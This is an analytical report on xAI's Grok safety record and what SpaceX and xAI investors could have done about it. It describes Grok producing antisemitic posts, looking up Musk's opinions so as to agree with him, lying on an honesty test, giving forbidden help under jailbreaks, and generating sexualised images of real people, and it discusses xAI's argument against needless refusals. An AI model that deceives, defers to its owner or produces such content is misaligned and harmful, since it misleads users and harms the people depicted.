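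The claim about Grok 4.5 comes from Forkast, a news site, and should be treated with caution. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* exists, so xAI was at worst late in publishing it.

xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card five days after launch, changing results on hacking, self-harm, honesty and legal work. It did publish some unflattering figures. Grok 4.6 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, better than Grok 4.5 had. On a different set, though, it gave forbidden help in 3.9% of cases, up from 1.5%. Most of the safety tests are xAI's own or ones it ran itself, although outside evaluators also checked the model's hacking abilities.

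SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) contains only two short paragraphs on safety. The company said Grok 4.7 was its best model at refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks, and reported that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on an internal hacking test. Grok 4.7 uses a new, larger base model and entirely new safeguards, so results from Grok 4.6 are a poor guide to it.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

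In early July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced". The incident involved a version earlier than Grok 4, but Grok 4 soon showed related problems.

xAI gave two causes for Grok 4's behaviour. When someone asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought about a subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so that it could agree with them. Marks had pointed to examples of Grok looking up Musk's views, including on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

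xAI fixed both faults by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it answers a user. It published the new instructions so that outsiders could read them. This was a quick fix, and it left the underlying model as it was. It also applied to Grok 4. The searches that xAI blamed do not explain why the earlier version had started praising Hitler, since the joke that Grok 4 found came from that episode.

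The second fault, the searches for Musk's opinions, should have been easy to catch. Users often ask "What do you think?", and a few trial conversations about politics would probably have exposed the problem. xAI said that it had spotted the problems itself and "immediately investigated & mitigated", but it did so after release.

In its August framework, xAI presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the public can see what the model writes and xAI can respond quickly. People do find faults this way, but they do so by reading abusive output that earlier testing would have spared them.

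The Grok 4 model card included a new test of political bias. xAI asked pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and had another AI model judge whether the tone of the two answers differed. A pair scored 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for a lot. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, which could mean that 72% of the pairs showed some bias, or that 36% showed a lot and the rest none. The test would not have detected the antisemitism seen in July, because a model can treat conservatives and liberals alike and still make antisemitic remarks.

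### The sexualised images

The lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images began in January 2026. On 22 January, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable". Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Grok's mobile app, website and X account. The reviewers criticised Grok's content moderation and weak age checks. At the time, Apple's app store rated the app as suitable from age 13, and Google's rated it for teenagers. The reviewers also noted that Grok was built into X, so its output could appear in public and go viral. With a separate image tool, a user would first have to save a picture and post it somewhere.

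xAI's framework did little to prevent this kind of harm. xAI had revised it on 30 December, shortly before the first class action. The revision focused on catastrophic risk, which California's law defines as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A fake sexual image of one person falls far below that level, and thousands of separate images might never count as one incident.

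Child sexual abuse material was an exception. xAI's general refusal policy, which covers harms less severe than the framework's catastrophic risks, required Grok to decline requests involving child sexual exploitation. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published two months before the lawsuits began, also described filters that blocked requests for such material. The card's examples of blocked subjects included weapons and self-harm, but not sexual images of real adults.

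xAI could therefore have followed its framework exactly and still released a tool that undressed people in photographs. An investor who had asked only for compliance with the framework would not have prevented the harm. They would have needed to ask for tests of image tools on pictures of real people, or for a rule that those tools stay off X until they passed.

The June 2026 framework still does not mention sexual images. xAI lists fundamental rights among the interests that severe risks can harm, and it may assess risks outside its four main categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The framework also does not mention the January complaints or any restrictions xAI adopted in response, so it does not show whether officials, lawsuits or customers prompted a particular change.

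xAI's newer test results do not settle whether the image tools are safe. Grok 4.6 refused every request in its child-safety test. But the model can only read images and produces text, so the result does not apply to the systems that make Grok's pictures.

### The engineer's lawsuit

On 9 June 2026, two days before SpaceX priced its shares, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. Kim says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

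Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months. He says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety and that this made unlawful acts almost certain, from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. According to the suit, Musk expected xAI to test properly for safety, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those directions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

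xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. These are one side's claims, and Kim is seeking damages. He also has a professional interest in the subject, because the Center for AI Safety had named him its president the week before. That is the organisation of Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who had defended the company over Grok 4.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised that employees could report breaches anonymously and be protected from retaliation. If Kim is right, xAI fired a senior employee over safety complaints within about six weeks of making that promise. The firing might not have broken the promise if his complaints were about safety in general rather than breaches of the framework.

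The suit also suggests that persuading Musk may not be enough for an investor. By Kim's account, Musk already wanted safety testing, but his co-founder did not carry it out. An investor with a promise from Musk would have needed a way to check that his staff were keeping it, such as test results or direct contact with the engineers.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Its panel of AI academics and governance experts grades companies from A to F in several areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In December 2025 xAI came fourth of eight companies, with an overall grade in the D range, according to Fortune (2025).

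By July 2026 xAI had fallen to seventh and received a failing grade overall, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. The top company, Anthropic, got a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave six of the nine companies failing grades for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI more capable than people. xAI was very probably one of the six.

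These grades depend on disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will do badly. Reviewers who care most about existential risk may also weigh problems differently from someone worried about fake images. The change in xAI's rank depends partly on its competitors, such as Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth. But xAI's grade also fell, and Common Sense Media reached a similarly harsh verdict by testing the product itself.

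The index is useful to investors mainly because it compares companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same commercial pressure as xAI, and all scored better. That gap is harder for xAI to explain than a general complaint about safety, which it could have answered by arguing that nobody in the industry has solved the problem.

### The case xAI and Musk make

Musk has called AI a threat to humanity's existence since 2014. He presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI when he founded it. He describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", a phrase he used again when xAI launched Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

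xAI treats honesty partly as a way to keep control of its models. Its framework lists a tendency to deceive among the traits that could make a model hard to control, and xAI trains Grok to be honest for that reason. The argument has some force. People can supervise a model much more easily if it accurately reports what it believes and what it has done, and a model that flatters its users may hide its mistakes.

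xAI has evidence of progress on honesty, but the figures are hard to compare. Grok 4.6 lied in 1.9% of cases on a revised version of MASK, compared with Grok 4's 43% on the original. The revised test no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, so some of the improvement comes from the scoring. On the same revised test, Grok 4.5 had done better, at 0.67%.

An honest model can also still cause harm. A truthful model could give correct instructions for growing a virus, and a sexualised image of a real person causes harm even if everyone knows it is fake. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions raise a separate concern, because a model that looks up its owner's view before answering is not seeking the truth independently.

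The company's other main argument is that needless refusals hinder legitimate work. A security engineer has to understand an attack to stop it, and a biologist may need help with an experiment that sounds alarming. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI emphasised preserving legitimate uses and promised never to switch users silently to a weaker model. Its 2025 frameworks also let Grok answer some sensitive questions if the information was already easy to find online, because xAI reasoned that refusing would achieve little.

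Neither Grok 4.6 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused any of the harmless requests on xAI's hacking test, but Grok helped with 6.9% of the risky ones and GPT-5.6 Sol helped with 35.7%. If the test is fair, Grok is now the stricter of the two in this area, despite its reputation for having few restrictions. However, xAI wrote the test and may have trained Grok on similar problems.

These results suggest that xAI can restrict Grok tightly without making it less useful to programmers, the main market for its newest models. But the two episodes that most damaged Grok's reputation involved a public chatbot and an image generator, for which xAI has published far fewer test results.

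## What investors can do about safety, and what they have done

xAI's investors could have raised any of these problems with Musk, but hardly any have done so in public. In January 2026, as Grok's sexualised images spread, The Atlantic asked several of xAI's top investors for comment and got no answer, according to *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem*, a short news item. Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle and AMD, which provide xAI with chips or other services, also kept quiet. No public statement about those images, or about Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, has surfaced from Fidelity, Baron, Humain, Kingdom Holding, MGX or the Qatari and Omani state funds.

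Investors who can call Musk directly have little reason to complain publicly, so some may have pressed him on safety in private. What investors bought, signed, voted on and sold is better evidence than their public silence.

### Conditions set when investing

The best time for an investor to ask for a commitment is before it invests. Musk's voting control would not have let him cancel a contract that xAI had signed, so a contractual promise about safety testing could have bound the company. But he could refuse to make the promise, and xAI usually had other willing investors.

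The promise would also have needed a penalty. If xAI had skipped a test and nothing had gone wrong, the investor would have lost no money, so a court would probably have awarded it little or nothing. A fund could have built in a penalty by paying in stages. For example, it could have committed $1 billion, paid half at once and owed the rest only after xAI published safety results for its next model. If xAI had launched the model without publishing results, it would have lost the remaining $500 million.

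A right to sell the shares back to xAI would have worked less well. The price of Series D shares doubled within about six months, so investors would have been unlikely to sell them back for what they had paid.

The published terms of xAI's shares include no safety condition, though the private agreements might contain one. Since the listing, most investors have bought SpaceX shares on an exchange, where they cannot negotiate terms. Negotiation is still possible for those who deal with SpaceX directly, such as the lenders behind its chip leases or Humain, its partner for data centres in Saudi Arabia.

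### Refusing the next round

Musk could not use his votes to make anyone invest, although xAI could usually replace an investor that refused. The Series E round closed during the image scandal, so it is a rough test of whether investors held back.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 30 December 2025 | The wave of sexualised images begins on X |
| 31 December 2025 | xAI has sold $13.5 billion of Series E stock |
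| 6 January 2026 | xAI announces that it has raised $20 billion |
| Mid-January | xAI blocks Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | Tesla agrees to invest $2 billion |
| 31 January | SpaceX agrees to buy xAI at the Series E price |

In *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion as Grok is investigated for deepfakes*, Schroeder wrote that investors "seemingly didn't mind". Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI*, contrasted the new money with a controversy that was shutting women out. Gizmodo noted that xAI even promoted Grok's "lightning-fast" image and video generation in its press release about the round.

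But most of these investors had decided before the scandal. About 70% of the equity had come in by the end of December, when the wave of images was a day or two old. A buyer who has signed a contract can usually withdraw only if the company breaks one of its conditions. The first $13.5 billion is therefore poor evidence of how investors reacted to the images.

The money that arrived later is more useful evidence. Investors paid another $5.87 billion in the weeks before SpaceX took over xAI, probably including Humain's $3 billion. Tesla signed after more than two weeks of bad publicity, at the price other investors had agreed to before the images appeared. Either Tesla thought the scandal had not reduced xAI's value, or it did not bargain over the price. Because Musk ran both companies, Tesla's decision is a weak guide to what an independent investor would have done.

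The antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a clearer test of how investors respond to safety problems. Series E investors had about five months to consider those posts, and Grok 4's launch without safety results, before they agreed on a price. They still paid twice the Series D price, and xAI raised more than it had asked for. Musk did not seem to expect much trouble either. Within a week of the posts, he promised Tesla's shareholders a vote on investing in xAI, according to Fortune (2025).

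The July posts did not stop xAI from raising money. xAI published its finished safety framework and the Grok 4 model card in August, between the two rounds. Investors may have asked for changes, but there is no evidence that they did, and public criticism could explain the timing just as well. If a fund stayed out in protest, the public record would not show this, because xAI named only some of the investors who bought.

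### Influence on the board

Musk can replace SpaceX's directors, but they can still question him in private. No public record shows Gracias, the head of Valor, or any other director bringing up Grok's safety.

Under American securities law, directors can be personally liable for a misleading prospectus unless they investigated it reasonably. SpaceX's directors therefore had good reason to ask about xAI's test results and user complaints before the June listing. The answers could have made the prospectus more accurate without making Grok any safer.

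Google has more ways to influence SpaceX than any other shareholder. Google's parent owns about 4.2% of SpaceX, a Google executive sits on the board, and Google rents computing power from SpaceX for about $920 million a month, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google also runs the app store for Android phones. SpaceX warned investors that Apple or Google could suspend or remove SpaceX's apps for breaking store rules, which could seriously limit their distribution.

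Google therefore did not need Musk's permission to act in January. But its own AI competes with Grok, so Musk could have portrayed a removal as an attack on a competitor. Google may also have judged that the restrictions xAI eventually imposed were enough.

### Votes and shareholder proposals

A shareholder who wanted SpaceX to publish safety results before each launch would first have to meet the company's strict rules for submitting a proposal. Musk could then vote it down. Even if 60% of the votes outside his control supported the proposal, it would receive only about 11% of the total, though the result might still embarrass him.

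SpaceX will probably hold its first annual meeting as a listed company in 2027, so shareholders have had little chance to act on safety. The closest precedent is Tesla's November 2025 shareholder vote on whether to invest in xAI. The vote took place four months after Grok's antisemitic posts, but the proposal's supporters did not ask for any safety conditions.

Investors could also put pressure on companies that own SpaceX stock, such as Nvidia. Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, so its investors could win a vote asking it to explain how it weighs safety when it funds a customer.

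### Suing over what SpaceX told investors

To sue on SpaceX's behalf, shareholders need 3% of its shares and, in practice, evidence of serious misconduct by a director. Shareholders who believe SpaceX misled them through false or incomplete statements can also seek compensation from the company.

SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode presented "heightened risks", including sexual images made without consent, misinformation and abusive content. It said these could lead to lawsuits, drive away users and advertisers, or limit where it could offer Grok. It also disclosed that authorities were investigating claims that people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children, and that regulators had already cut off its access to some markets.

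The warnings probably protect SpaceX more than the public. Securities law penalizes a company for misleading investors about a danger, not for selling a dangerous product. By describing the risks, SpaceX made it harder for shareholders to claim that it had hidden them, without having to remove either mode.

A warning can still mislead investors if it leaves out something important. Gruber (2026) quoted a news report in which two recent xAI employees estimated that pornography, adult role-play and similar uses accounted for well over half of Grok's traffic. According to the same report, SpaceX promoted the popularity of its AI video tools before the listing but did not mention how much of the demand came from Grok's looser content rules.

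If those estimates are right, a shareholder could argue that SpaceX left out important information. But estimates from two employees are weak evidence, and they concern traffic rather than revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, renting out computing power brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SpaceX could argue that its investors cared more about the computing contracts than about how people used Grok.

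#### Who could bring the claim

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares under a misleading prospectus sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Council of Institutional Investors noted in its 9 June letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), that the Supreme Court has called a company's liability "virtually absolute". But buyers must show that their own shares came from the offering, which becomes practically impossible once older shares trade alongside the new ones.

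Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements in a registration statement, but they must show that their shares were sold under it. SpaceX let many early holders start selling two trading days after its first quarterly results, which came out on 4 August. People who bought on the market after that will struggle to show which shares they bought, so buyers could clearly use Section 11 for only about eight weeks. Investors who received SpaceX stock in exchange for xAI shares cannot use it for those shares, because they did not get them in the offering.

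The compensation could also be small. Someone who paid $135 in June had lost about $3 a share by 4 December, or $3,000 on 1,000 shares. Unless a court strikes down SpaceX's ban on class actions, that person would have to sue alone.

Shareholders did not file any of the best-known lawsuits over Grok. In August, SpaceX reported setting aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs of all kinds (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). That is about 0.02% of the company's market value in early December, too little for most shareholders to notice.

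### Selling the shares

SpaceX's lock-up was looser than the usual six months. Musk and certain large holders had to wait more than a year, but the Council of Institutional Investors described earlier release dates for most other early holders. They could sell 20% of their shares after the second-quarter results, 7% on each of five dates from late August to late October, and 28% after the third-quarter results:

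20% + (5 × 7%) + 28% = 83%

Another 10% would have become available in August if the share price had stayed high enough, which it almost certainly did not. Fortune (2026) estimated that the release after the third-quarter results alone would cover roughly 900 million shares, more than SpaceX sold in the offering. Many of xAI's former investors have therefore had a chance to sell their shares. No known announcement links a sale to Grok's safety.

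Selling shares could put some pressure on SpaceX because it pays for acquisitions in stock. In the second quarter it agreed to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in shares, which takes about 444 million shares at $135 each. Even if sellers pushed the price down 22%, to $105, the purchase would take 571 million shares, and the extra 127 million would dilute existing holders, including Musk, by only about 1%.

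Some investors can hardly sell. In their letter to SpaceX, Levine and colleagues explained that public pension funds keep much of their money in funds that track the whole American stock market. If SpaceX joins the main indexes, those funds will buy it automatically. The officials called SpaceX "an unavoidable holding", which is one reason they cared so much about shareholders' rights.

### Public criticism

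Anyone can criticise SpaceX without its permission, and pension funds did so before the listing. Levine and colleagues brought up lawsuits over SpaceX's environmental impact and the safety of Tesla's Autopilot, but they did not mention Grok, even though they wrote only four months after the image scandal. Their demands were about control, and included ending Musk's extra votes within seven years and giving unaffiliated shareholders a separate vote on large deals with his other companies.

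The Council of Institutional Investors made similar demands. Its members could have gained some indirect influence over safety if SpaceX had agreed, but even with one vote per share, Musk would still have had by far the largest block of votes.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, came closer to addressing safety. In June it complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing had left out information about xAI, according to Bloomberg Government. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it could not threaten to sell.

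The most direct appeal about safety came from outside the investment world. WIRED reported that the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards and other critics wrote to SpaceX's prospective investors in May 2026 about "unpriced risks" at xAI. They cited the sexualised images and an earlier episode in which Grok brought up "white genocide" unprompted, and they wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan if it kept developing frontier models. An investor could have made that request a condition of buying shares, but none seems to have backed it publicly.

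Public pressure changed Grok in January, though investors played no visible part. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described the changes in PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026). X first limited people's ability to request images from Grok in public posts, then made image generation a paid feature. After several more days of outrage, it blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing. The process took about two weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia suspended Grok that month, and authorities in Britain, Canada, France and California were looking into the images.

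### A customer with more leverage than most shareholders

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, which competes with xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. One month's fee was more than the AI segment's entire revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in SpaceX's prospectus with those in Anthropic's October filing for its own share offering:

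| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December |
| Maximum total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Sometime in 2029 |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

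One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed the same.

Anthropic could threaten to leave unless xAI tested Grok more carefully, and Musk could not outvote it. SpaceX would lose Anthropic's payments if it left, whereas it loses no revenue when a shareholder sells. But the threat is limited because Anthropic cannot give notice before January and needs the chips, and SpaceX told regulators that other customers would easily take up the capacity. In November, Musk said Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026). That is about seven times the computing capacity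 SpaceX had in mid-2026, so Anthropic does not appear to be preparing to leave.

#### The safety condition Musk described

The only publicly known safety condition in SpaceX's relationship with Anthropic covers Anthropic's AI, not Grok. In posts that Willison quotes, Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. He also wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed.

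It is unclear whether the contract contains that right. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not mention it. SpaceX has not published the agreements. It told regulators it did not have to, because the agreements were ordinary business contracts that either side could end on 90 days' notice. During the initial period, when neither side can cancel, SpaceX would need a specific clause to reclaim the chips over safety. After that, it could give notice for any reason.

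The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that in late May Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". Musk had met Anthropic's staff, asked about safety and kept a way out of the deal, and xAI's investors could have asked him for much the same.

The contract further reduces those investors' influence. Stanciuc reported that the AI unit made its first profit in the third quarter, so it depends less on new money from shareholders. But the same income makes it easier for SpaceX to be cautious, because it could delay a new version of Grok for months and still collect Anthropic's rent.

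### Would stronger investors have made Grok safer?

Musk's control could arguably protect safety. Investors with more power might have demanded faster growth, whereas a founder who cannot be fired is free to ignore such demands and hold back a dangerous model for a year.

Investors' influence on safety depends on what the founder wants. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* traced the image scandal to xAI's effort to attract more users. In December 2025 the company built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter a picture. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said this let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. Nothing suggests that investors demanded the change, and Musk had enough votes to refuse if they had.

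The objection is still right that moving votes from Musk to shareholders who want quick profits would not reliably make Grok safer. A requirement to publish test results before each launch would help no matter who held the votes, because regulators, customers and the public could also use the results.

Another objection is that these investors chose Musk knowing how he runs companies. That is largely fair to those who bought Series E shares, since they knew about the July posts and the missing safety results. It is less fair to SpaceX's earlier investors, who had backed a rocket and satellite company and acquired xAI through a merger they could not stop. It is also less fair to pension funds that track an index, because they will not have chosen Musk.

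Even investors who accepted the risk of losing their own money could reasonably have asked xAI to reduce the risk to other people, because the women and children in Grok's images had not agreed to it.
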